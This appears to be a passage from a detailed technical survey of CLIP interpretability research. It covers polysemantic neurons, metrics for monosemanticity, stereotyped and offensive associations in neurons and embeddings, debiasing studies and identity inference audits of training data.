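One bird neuron counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and several other birds. Another counted as evidence for violins, banjos and other string instruments, and a third for several breeds of dog. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The neurons roughly followed that hierarchy, even though CLIP's training didn't include it. They also grouped some classes less conventionally, such as those related to water.

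Many of the neurons the probe used therefore represent something broader than a single class. But we can't infer from the probe's accuracy whether they are monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both birds and tax forms is as useful for recognising birds in ImageNet as one that responds only to birds, because ImageNet has no class for tax forms. Several polysemantic neurons can also identify a class together. If one responds to ships and cars, another to ships and bridges, and a third to ships and maps, the sum of their activations will usually be highest for ships.

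### Second-order effects in transformers

Researchers can also measure how a neuron changes the image embedding, rather than what activates it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) did this for transformer-based models in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. The neurons they studied are in the layers between the attention layers, and each has a separate activation for every image patch and for the class token.

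Gandelsman and colleagues measured each neuron's second-order effect, which is the contribution that reaches the output through later attention heads. They chose this measure because a neuron's direct contribution to the final embedding is negligible. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average and observing the output is also misleading, because other neurons carry the same information and can compensate.

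A neuron in layer l with activation p_i at token i adds p_i · w to that token, where w is a fixed vector. In a later layer l′, attention head h forms a weighted sum of the tokens, with attention weights a_i, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W_VO. A final matrix P projects the result into the space shared with captions. Adding up all these paths for image I gives

φ(I) = Σ_l′ Σ_h Σ_i (p_i · a_i) · (P W_VO w)

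The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a fixed vector for each head. For example, if the neuron has an activation of 2 on a patch with an attention weight of 0.3, and 1 on a patch with a weight of 0.1, the head's vector is multiplied by 0.7. The formula leaves out paths that pass through other neurons.

In ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, Gandelsman and colleagues found the largest effects in layers 8 to 10. Replacing all the second-order effects of layer 9 with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages lowered it only to 52.3%, presumably because the rest of the network compensated.

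Each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images. Replacing a neuron's effect with its average in all images except those where the effect was largest barely changed accuracy. Doing this in only the 100 images with the largest effects lowered accuracy significantly.

Replacing each neuron's effect with a single direction also caused a negligible loss of accuracy. In layer 9, these directions explained only 48.2% of the variance in the effects, so the rest evidently matters little for distinguishing ImageNet classes.

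#### Describing the directions in words

Since the directions are in the same space as caption embeddings, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate each one as a weighted sum of text embeddings. They used two lists of candidate texts, one of 30,000 common English words and one of image descriptions. Here are some of the texts with the largest positive weights for three neurons in layer 9:

| Neuron | Words | Image descriptions |
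|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes, extreme weather, a holiday service |
| 391 | woodworking, cedar, heirloom | a wooden sled, a wooden cutting board, beach accessories |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that the neurons are polysemantic. That seems right for neuron 2914, but neuron 4 seems closer to representing a single topic, winter. Snow, school closings and Advent services look nothing alike, but they come up at the same time of year.

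The method also tends to make neurons look more mixed than they are. Each description in the table comes from a sum of 128 texts. After the first few, the algorithm keeps adding more of them to fit whatever is left of the vector, so even a monosemantic neuron could end up with some strange texts.

Their adversarial images are better evidence. They generated pictures containing concepts that share neurons with the wrong class, and report what they call a significant success rate at making CLIP misclassify them. Sharing neurons between concepts can therefore cause errors, whether or not one calls the neurons polysemantic.

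### Neuron-head pairs in ResNets

Bu and Gandelsman adapted this approach to the attention-pooling layer of the ResNet models. For each position i in the image, let z_i be the list of activations, with one number per neuron. The pooling layer adds the average of all positions as an extra position and adds information about location. Each head h then forms a weighted sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W^h, so the image embedding is

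Σ_h Σ_i a_i^h z_i W^h

Multiplying the list z_i by the matrix W^h means multiplying each neuron's activation by its own row of the matrix and adding up the results. The contribution of neuron n through head h is therefore

r^(n,h) = (Σ_i a_i^h z_i^n) · W^(n,h)

where z_i^n is the neuron's activation at position i and W^(n,h) is its row. The bracket is a single number and the row never changes, so each neuron-head pair can only move the embedding along one line.

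The table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in percent. It extends the comparison from the section on emotion neurons to more directions and a larger model.

| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7 | 73.9 |

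The last row follows from the formula above, although Bu and Gandelsman present it as an experimental finding. The other rows are more informative. A neuron's total contribution could vary in up to 48 directions because RN50x16 has 48 heads, but using two directions recovers more than half of the accuracy lost by using only one.

However, the number of directions doesn't show how many concepts a neuron responds to. If a neuron fires for both waste containers and necklaces, each of its pairs moves the embedding along the same line in either case. Bu and Gandelsman acknowledge that the pairs remain polysemantic. For example, the top images for the pair that responds to butterflies on clothing include one that doesn't fit.

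To compare pairs with neurons, they took the ten images with the largest contributions for each and measured how widely those images' embeddings were spread. Far more pairs than neurons had a small spread, but these are raw counts. There are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so more pairs would have a small spread even if the proportion were the same for both.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no human rater. It measures how similar the images that activate a neuron are to one another. For each neuron, they rescale the activations so that the lowest in a large set of images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A separate image encoder provides the cosine similarity s_nm between images n and m. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different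 images, weighted by the product of their rescaled activations ã:

MS = Σ ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ ã_n ã_m

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. Under that formula, a feature that is inactive for most images could never score close to 1. The paper reports many scores close to 1, so the researchers presumably used the version above.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to a CLIP ViT-L model. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of the class token or of the final embedding. They compared these with features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations. The table gives results for the final embedding and one type of autoencoder. The similarities come from either DINOv2, which was trained without captions, or a smaller CLIP model.

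| Units | DINOv2: mean | DINOv2: best | CLIP: mean | CLIP: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 raw neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 768 sparse features | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 3,072 sparse features | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 49,152 sparse features | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Across all the layers and both types of autoencoder, the best sparse feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00 with DINOv2, but the averages were 0.23 or lower. A perfect score doesn't necessarily mean a feature is useful, since one that fires for only two nearly identical pictures would also get it.

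#### Why the raw neurons score so low

The raw neurons of DINOv2's final embedding have a mean score of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of only 0.0002. The rescaling is a more likely reason for this narrow spread than all the neurons being equally polysemantic. A raw neuron here can be positive or negative, so rescaling puts an ordinary image near the middle of the range instead of at 0.

Suppose a set of 1,000 images includes ten of parrots, which have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and all other pairs of images have a similarity of 0. A sparse feature that activates at 1 on the parrots and 0 on everything else scores 0.8. A raw neuron that activates at 1 on the parrots and 0.5 on everything else has the same ten top images but scores only about 0.0003, because the 990 other images dominate the average.

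The raw scores are therefore probably close to the average similarity of any two images, which is near zero for DINOv2 and about 0.48 for CLIP. This would explain why the scores depend so much on the encoder and so little on the neuron. The comparison still shows that sparse features are active for images that are more alike, but it exaggerates how bad the raw neurons are.

#### What the score rewards

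The score usually agrees with people's judgements. Pach and colleagues showed 71 online workers the top 16 images for each neuron in a pair and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected 1,000 comparisons, with three answers each. The majority answer matched the score in 79% of comparisons. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

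However, the question is partly about similarity, which is what the score measures. The pictures also came from ImageNet, which has few images of printed words, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a set of costumes, comic books and the word "spider".

The score also tends to be lower for features that represent broad concepts. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals, with its features arranged in five levels from general to specific. The average score rose from 0.06 at the most general level to 0.24 at the most specific. A feature for "plant" would score badly even though it represents a single concept, because plants such as cacti and ferns look very different.

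Pach and colleagues also tested how features affect a model's output, which the MonoSemanticity score doesn't measure. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a love poem while raising the value of one feature in its image encoder. As the value increased, the poem turned into one about pencils. Joseph and colleagues also tested the effects of features when they switched some off to weaken typographic attacks.

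### Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, measured polysemanticity with words instead of visual similarity. For each neuron, they selected 15 image patches and had GPT-4o describe each with three words, preferably words that applied to several patches. A second language model merged words with the same meaning. The score is the entropy of the word frequencies, divided by its maximum:

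H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log M

where p_i is the share of word i and M is the number of different words. If all 45 words are different, the score is 1. Short lists are padded with dummy words up to 15, so even a neuron whose 15 patches all get the same three words scores about 0.70. When human raters compared 300 pairs of neurons, they agreed with the score 75% of the time.

A ResNet-50 from CLIP scored as more polysemantic than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This may not contradict the idea that CLIP has unusually clear neurons, because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the image patches used for scoring came from ImageNet's validation set, which resembles the ImageNet model's training data but not CLIP's. A Spider-Man neuron has little to respond to in ImageNet, so its 15 patches could easily look like a random mixture.

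They also suggest that CLIP's neurons may really be more polysemantic, because its training data covers many more subjects and each neuron has to represent more of them. Repeating the test with web images, like those Hoang and colleagues used, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The scores also depend on how patches are selected. When Yu and colleagues chose patches by their relevance to the network's prediction, deeper ImageNet ResNets scored as more polysemantic than shallower ones. When they chose the patches that most activated each neuron, the trend reversed. In both CLIP and the ImageNet model, scores were lowest in the last stage of the network, where Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons.

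### Counting colour neurons

In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested whether neurons respond to the same colour in both pictures and text, which none of these scores measures. They made 495,000 Stroop images with an added background, so that the colour named by the word, the colour of the letters and the colour of the background were always different.

CLIP did badly, as it did in the Stroop test by Goh and colleagues. When asked for the colour of the letters, it gave the colour the word named for 59.5% of the images, the background colour for 38.0% and the right answer for only 2.4%. On a white background, it was right 16.7% of the time.

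For each neuron, Arias and colleagues took the images that activated it most and calculated what share of the total activation came from images with a given colour in a given role. They then sorted the neurons into types:

| Type | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Colour | One colour, in the letters or the background |
| Any word | Any written word |
| Colour word | One colour name, whatever the colour of its letters |
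| Multimodal colour | One colour as a word, in the letters and in the background |
| Not activated | None of the images strongly |

Neurons for written words were common, especially in the deepest layers. Multimodal colour neurons were less common, and they appeared in earlier layers than the multimodal neurons found in previous studies. Arias and colleagues think this is because colour is a simpler property than, say, a person's identity.

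These counts depend on the threshold for a high share. Red can appear in only one role in each image, so the shares for the word, the letters and the background can't add up to more than 1. A balanced neuron for red would have a share of about 1/3 for each role, while a neuron that ignores colour would have about 1/11. A strict threshold would therefore miss multimodal neurons, and a loose one would include neurons that respond mainly to one role.

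I also doubt that neurons in early layers can recognise written words. Each receives input from only a small part of the image, and may respond to letter shapes that are common in one colour name. Testing them with related words, such as "banana" for yellow, would help to settle this. The yellow neuron that Goh and colleagues describe in the last layer does respond to such words.

### Facets, topics and mixtures

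When a neuron responds to very different images, the images may be facets of one idea, like Spider-Man's costume and the word "spider", or they may belong to one topic, like Trump and Pence. Or they may be unrelated, like waste containers and necklaces.

Goh and colleagues generally prefer the topic interpretation, which fits the Trump neuron well but the necklaces badly. The neurons may not all be of the same kind, though, and judging by the sample of 50, roughly a fifth are mixtures. The categories also overlap, since the Philadelphia neuron could have begun with a shared spelling and become a mixture.

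The MonoSemanticity score can't distinguish a neuron that responds to one concept in both pictures and words from a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. Like the similarity measure discussed under brand neurons, it penalises a neuron for responding to both pictures and words. A neuron that responds equally to Spider-Man's costume and the word "spider" scores about 0.3 if similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0 between them. A neuron that responds equally to parrots and rulers gets the same score if the similarities are the same. Using CLIP to measure similarity would probably raise the first neuron's score, because CLIP places a word near the thing it names, but it would also mean evaluating CLIP by its own associations, including those that make typographic attacks work.

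Captions might be a better basis for comparison. Photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book covers and pictures of his name probably have captions with many words in common, while those for parrots and rulers don't. A score based on shared caption words would be higher for facets and topics than for mixtures. Facets and topics would still be hard to tell apart, because captions for photographs of Pence often mention Trump.

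## Association tests: stereotyped and offensive links in neurons and embeddings

Some neurons in RN50x4 respond to subjects linked by a stereotype. In OpenAI's examples, unit 1895 links the Middle East with terrorism, unit 395 links immigration with Latin America, and unit 1257 fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared this last response to earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considers unacceptable.

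Goh and colleagues describe what seems to be the first of these units as a "terrorism/Islam" neuron. It responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Shared spelling can't explain this grouping, as it might for "Philadelphia" and "Philip". But they published no conditional-probability plot for any of the three units, so, unlike for one of the Africa neurons, we don't know which images dominate at each level of activation.

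Combinations of neurons can encode similar associations. When Goh and colleagues added together the neurons that respond to Russia on a map, the sum responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that white nationalists in the United States have used as a symbol. The researchers doubted that Russians would recognise Pepe as a symbol of their country, and concluded that CLIP had learned how Americans see Russia.

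Some of the emotion combinations are also troubling. The neurons for "accepted" include one that responds to LGBT symbols, those for "confident" include one for overweight people, and those for "pressured" include one for Asian culture. Goh and colleagues suspect CLIP uses spurious correlations to match captions about feelings. Captions about coming out or body positivity could have produced the first two associations, but nobody traced them to the training data. The method uses no photographs, so it doesn't show how often CLIP would call an overweight person confident.

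### Similarity between pictured words

Goh and colleagues also looked for the link between Islam and terrorism across the whole layer. They used the same picture-based word embeddings as for "France" and "Xbox", with the average over 10,000 English words subtracted. Among words that didn't contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "Terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, but mostly because both are black text on a white background. Suppose one neuron responds to black text, and two others each respond to a different one of the two words. The words' activations might be (7, 1, 0) and (7, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 49/50, or 0.98. Subtracting the shared part, (7, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.

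The ranking is more informative than the 0.52, since Goh and colleagues don't report how similarities are distributed over other pairs of words. The ranking is good evidence that the association extends beyond one neuron. However, the association could come from captions that accuse Muslims of terrorism, news reports about an attack on a mosque or articles that criticise the stereotype, since all of these use the two words together. The test also uses pictures of words, so it doesn't show how CLIP treats photographs of Muslims.

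### Offensive labels for photographs of faces

In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues tested for this kind of effect using images of people's faces. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports the same experiment and identifies the model as ViT-L/14. The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of faces chosen to balance race, gender and age. The labels covered seven racial categories for men and for women, plus "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage of faces that received an offensive label.

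| FairFace category | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to 4.9% of the faces, and to Black faces almost twice as often as to any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. White faces received these labels most often, which doesn't fit the usual stereotype, possibly because captions seldom mention that someone is white. The correct label for a White face may then have a low score, making CLIP more likely to choose "suspicious person" instead.

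The choice of labels had a large effect. None of the original labels described a child, and CLIP gave 35.0% of children aged three to nine a crime-related or non-human label. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19, the share fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while for adults it fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues don't give the rates by race with the extra label, so we can't tell whether adding it also narrowed the gap for Black faces.

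Adding one label can greatly change the probabilities of the others, as an invented example shows. A face has a similarity of 0.20 to "human being" and 0.22 to "suspicious person". With a scale factor of 100, the softmax gives them probabilities of 12% and 88%. If someone adds a more natural description with a similarity of 0.25, the new label gets 95% and "suspicious person" falls to 5%, even though the image and its similarity to "suspicious person" haven't changed.

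This makes it hard to compare results from different sets of labels. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) describes a similar test on the Chicago Face Database, with "human being" and seven offensive classes as the options. OpenAI's CLIP associated nearly 87% of the faces with the offensive classes, particularly "suspicious person". People rarely caption a portrait "human being", so much of the difference from the FairFace results could come from that label, though the face collections also differ.

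In a replication of the FairFace test, *DataComp* (2023) reports that its models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any group. CLIP-type models trained on web data therefore don't always reproduce OpenAI's result. Some of the models were trained on images with blurred faces, which might have helped, but the replication doesn't establish why the rate was so low. The models trained on blurred faces also classified 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men in FairFace as women.

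#### Labels with a low probability

Agarwal and colleagues also gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. When they kept only labels with a probability above 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A program that shows only the most probable label would hide these associations, but a search engine that tags each picture with many labels could reveal them.

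Given labels collected from three commercial image-recognition services, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men, and words for hair and appearance more often to women. The only occupations it attached more often to women were newscaster, television presenter, newsreader and judge.

Drawing a circle around someone in a photograph can also bring out an offensive association. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) describes a picture of a man and a woman in which circling either person raised CLIP's scores for "missing person" and "suspected murderer". The paper suggests that this happens because CLIP's training data includes missing-person notices and police footage with people circled. This is a single example, but it shows that CLIP can label people based on how similar pictures were used online rather than on anything they did.

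### Associations in the training data

OpenAI's training data isn't public, so researchers have looked for the source of these associations in LAION's datasets. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in that dataset. They then compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the whole dataset.

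In the crime-related images, the share of men was 57% higher than usual. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, and the share perceived as Black was 51% higher. The shares perceived as White and East Asian were each 22% lower. If OpenAI's data was similar, CLIP could easily have learned an association like unit 1895's from web captions.

But these counts don't match the FairFace results well. White faces were less common than expected next to crime words in LAION-400M, yet they received the most crime-related labels from OpenAI's model. The two datasets may differ, and the competing labels probably also matter. Girrbach and colleagues' racial categories are uncertain too. Two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier (kappa of 0.654 against 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement).

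Filtering may strengthen such associations. LAION-400M keeps only image-text pairs whose CLIP similarity is at least 0.3. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that this passes CLIP's own offensive associations on to the new dataset. If CLIP wrongly assigns a high similarity to a man's face and the word "criminal", a photograph of him with that caption is more likely to pass the filter. The argument is plausible, but measuring the effect would require the pairs that the filter rejected.

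#### Larger datasets

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* compares a model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B-en. With the larger dataset, the share of Black women's faces for which "criminal" was the top label rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. The average probability of "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women and from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men.

These are large increases, but the datasets differ in filtering as well as size. LAION-2B has a lower similarity threshold, 0.28, so it includes pairs that LAION-400M's filter would have excluded. Training models on random samples of different sizes from one collection would separate the two effects.

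Other associations can be weaker in models trained on the larger dataset. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) generated images from celebrities' names and counted how many a safety filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. For five female celebrities, the filter flagged an average of 37 images out of 100 with a model trained on LAION-400M and 17 with one trained on LAION-2B. The average with OpenAI's model was 66, and individual counts ranged from 9 to 94. For four male celebrities, the averages were between 10 and 14 with all three models.

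### Gender associations in embeddings

Association tests on embeddings measure whether a word is closer to one group of images than to another. To measure gender bias for a category c, such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues calculate

d(c) = (mean cos(x, c) for images x of women − mean cos(y, c) for images y of men) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the similarities over all the images. For example, if the average similarity to "sailor" is 0.22 for images of women and 0.24 for images of men, and s is 0.02, then d is −1. A gap of 0.02 looks small, but a ranking depends on which similarities are higher, so it can put many more men near the top of the results for "sailor".

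Girrbach and colleagues compared d with the training data for 2,261 social categories. For each category, they found the LAION-400M images whose captions mention it, kept those showing only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. In a linear regression, these shares explained 57–71% of the variance in d, depending on which images they used to test CLIP. They round this to 60–70% of gender bias in the abstract.

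That figure describes differences between categories. If a model associated every category more strongly with men by the same amount, the line would move down, but the share of variance explained would stay the same. The result is also a correlation, although it would be surprising if the captions had no effect. Girrbach and colleagues found the results for race inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

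*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests whether associations in embeddings carry over to the images a model retrieves. It measures links between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures, then checks search results for the same bias. The paper reports robust evidence that the associations carry over, but states that it doesn't fully establish causality.

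#### Images generated from a caption

Kazemi and colleagues make such associations visible with model inversion, which works like feature visualization but optimises the image to match a caption rather than to activate a neuron. At each step, they slightly shift the image or change its colours, and they penalise rough textures.

One test used ViT-B/16 to generate 100 images for each caption and another CLIP model to classify each image as a man or a woman. The classifier labeled 98 of the images for "a successful student in university" as men. It labeled all 100 as women for each of the captions about a nurse, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife, and at most 3 as women for each of those about a firefighter, a construction worker and a mechanic.

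The results for social status are less clear evidence of a stereotype. "A person with a high-paying job" produced 96 men, but "a person with a low-paying job" produced 97, and a caption describing a thief or dangerous person produced 96. CLIP seems to default to men whether the description is flattering or not.

The percentages probably exaggerate the strength of the associations. Because the procedure finds the best match, nearly all the images may show men even if men match a caption only slightly better than women. For comparison, 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M are men and 35% are women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP may not behave in ordinary use as it does when generating images.

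### Attempts to remove the associations

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna et al., 2026) tested a ViT-L/14 model, trained on LAION-2B, with 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The model's labels differed significantly between men and women in 19 occupations. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. It labelled 20.1% of male nurses as doctors, compared with 3.1% of female nurses.

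To measure such differences, they used Cramér's V. With two groups, it is

V = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of photographs and χ² measures how far the labels differ from what one would expect if gender made no difference. V is 0 if men and women receive each label equally often, and 1 if gender completely separates the labels they receive. If a model labelled 39 of 100 male doctors and 78 of 100 female doctors as nurses, and made no other distinction, V would be about 0.40.

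Yasser and colleagues looked for attention heads whose outputs resembled captions about gender, and replaced the outputs of four such heads with their averages over all the images. Overall V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.42%. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not have the same effect. Replacing those of the heads they found for age had weaker and less consistent effects.

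A reduction of 5% leaves most of the bias in place. To choose the heads, the researchers tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds on the test images and kept the pair that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. The random heads were not selected this way, so the comparison may overstate how much the chosen heads differ from them. The researchers present their method as a way to diagnose bias and advise against using it as a fix, because removing a head can shift the bias towards another group.

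#### Switching off features for gender

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used sparse autoencoders to look for "social neurons". For gender, these are features active for at least 90% of the examples of one gender but fewer than 90% of the other's. The team set the most active such feature for each gender to zero and mixed the result with the original embedding.

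They then used captions that don't mention gender, such as ones about occupations, to search a set of cropped faces. A face gives no real evidence of someone's job, so a consistent preference for men or women must come from the model's associations. The measure, Max Skew, is usually the natural logarithm of the most overrepresented group's share divided by its fair share. If 700 of the top 1,000 faces are men, Max Skew is ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. The table gives values multiplied by 100 for captions covering adjectives, occupations, activities and stereotypes. Lower values are better because they mean less skew.

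| Model and method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, unchanged | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Sparse features off, image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Sparse features off, text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| ViT-L/14-336, unchanged | 19.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
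| The encoder's own neurons | 17.3 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| Sparse features off, image encoder | 12.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Sparse features off, text encoder | 16.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 21.2 |

Projection, which removes gender-related directions from the caption embeddings, reduced bias for adjectives and activities but made it worse for occupations and much worse for stereotypes. Bend-VLM, which adjusts its correction for each caption, did well on all four. An and colleagues' method, applied to the text encoder, did better than Bend-VLM for adjectives and stereotypes but not for occupations or activities.

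An and colleagues adapted the MMNeuron method to find gender-specific neurons in the ViT-L/14-336 encoder. Intervening on these neurons reduced the skew for occupations but increased it for activities. Switching off sparse features in the image encoder reduced the skew for all four kinds of caption. This difference fits the idea that individual neurons often combine gender with other subjects, but it may also arise because the two methods select their targets differently.

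An and colleagues report that their method preserved the models' general performance. They contrast it with pruning, which deletes selected weights and, in earlier work, reduced bias but also substantially reduced general ability. But general benchmarks can miss problems with specific uses. For example, suppressing a feature for women could worsen the results of a search for "a female firefighter", where the user wants the model to use gender.

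Both 2026 studies examined older CLIP models, so their figures may not apply to newer encoders such as SigLIP 2. An and colleagues also tested two larger models that answer questions about images. In one, InternVL2, their method made answers differ by gender 40–50% less often.

### From a neuron to a decision

A neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't make a model prejudiced. RN50x4 has a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content. Goh and colleagues point out that this neuron might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Switching it off could then make the model worse at moderating content. Similarly, the Trump neuron's negative responses to symbols of black and gay rights don't show that CLIP treats those movements unfairly.

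The link between unit 1257 and the offensive labels for Black faces is also unproven. The unit is in RN50x4, while Agarwal and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, a transformer that has no such unit. Both models may have learned the same association from the same training data, but the face test can't show that this neuron affects any labels. One could test this by giving RN50x4 the same faces and labels with unit 1257 on and then off.

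The two 2026 studies provide better evidence, because they changed something inside the model and measured the effect on its output. The attention heads that Yasser and colleagues changed had a small effect on which occupation the model chose, and the features that An and colleagues changed had a larger effect on which faces it ranked first. Neither study examined what people do with such results. An employer who searches a collection of portraits for "a photo of a CEO" may or may not notice that nearly all the results are men and correct for it.

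OpenAI hopes that inspecting neurons can reveal problems before a model is in use, since many biases are hard to anticipate. Tests of outputs usually cover race, gender and age because researchers already expect bias there. RN50x4 has a neuron that responds to children, toys, children's drawings and the words "mom" and "dad". This led Goh and colleagues to wonder whether CLIP might treat parents differently when a child's drawing is in the background. Testing on FairFace would not have raised this question, because its images are cropped to faces.

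## Recognition tests: which faces and identities CLIP knows

CLIP can link a face to a particular person as well as to a race or gender, although OpenAI never trained it for face recognition. Captions for photographs of Barack Obama often include his name, so training moves the embeddings of his face closer to those of captions that name him. CLIP can then identify people in photographs through zero-shot classification, using a list of names as the classes.

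Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The ViT-L/14 model picked the right name for 59.2% of the pictures from a list of 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. RN50x4 managed 52.8% with 100 names. They didn't consider these results competitive with dedicated systems such as Google's Celebrity Recognition, but found them notable because CLIP had learned the names from its ordinary training data.

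### Testing whether someone was in the training data

A face gives few clues to a person's name, so if a model can pick the right name for a face from a list of 1,000, its training data probably contained that person's picture and name together. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* to design an audit they call an identity inference attack.

To test whether a person was in CLIP's training data, an auditor needs the person's name, up to 30 photographs of them, and a way to submit images and captions to the model. The auditor puts the real name in a list of 1,000 candidates made from common American first names and surnames, then inserts each candidate into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of a person named X". For each template, CLIP matches every photograph to a name, and the most frequent name is the prediction. If the prediction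 is the real name for at least one template, the auditor concludes that the person was in the training data.

CLIP can misname most of the photographs and still identify the person, because the most common name wins. If nine of the 30 photographs get the right name, four get the same wrong name, and the other 17 each get a different wrong name, the right name wins with 30% of the votes.

The audit uses only the model's choice of caption, so it doesn't need access to neurons and works on both ResNets and transformers. The link between face and name can affect that choice only by changing the similarity between photograph and caption, whether it involves one neuron or hundreds. The audit therefore can't show which units store the link.

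#### Success rates and photographs per person

Hintersdorf and colleagues first audited three transformer-based models trained on LAION-400M. All 507 celebrities they checked from a standard face collection appeared in LAION-400M's captions, so they added 18 European actors and kept only people with fewer than 300 appearances. This left 144 people in the training data and eight outside it.

They also trained 18 CLIP models on CC3M, a set of 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose captions replace names with words such as "actor". They added captioned photographs of 100 celebrities to this set, with between 1 and 75 pairs per person depending on the model, and added none of another 100 celebrities.

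Using 30 photographs per person, the audit detected over 69% of the tested people who were in LAION-400M, and over 95% of the celebrities added to CC3M when each had 75 image-text pairs. It wrongly flagged none of the eight tested people who were not in LAION-400M, and fewer than 1.8% of those who were not in CC3M.

Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures of a person in the training data. For the CC3M transformer, the rate was 24.9% for people with one picture and about two-thirds for people with ten. For the largest LAION model, it was about three in five for people with 25 to 50 pictures among 400 million pairs. The CC3M models went through their training data 50 times, so even a single picture was repeated 50 times.

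The low false-alarm rates should be interpreted with caution. Zero errors among eight people is compatible with a true error rate of about 30%. Hintersdorf and colleagues also calculate the risk of a chance match as 1/1,000 raised to the power of the number of photographs, which assumes that CLIP's predictions are independent. But pictures of one person look alike, so CLIP may predict the same name for nearly all of them. If every name were equally likely, that name would be correct one time in 1,000. Over 21 templates, the risk could reach about 2%, which is close to the rate they observed on CC3M.

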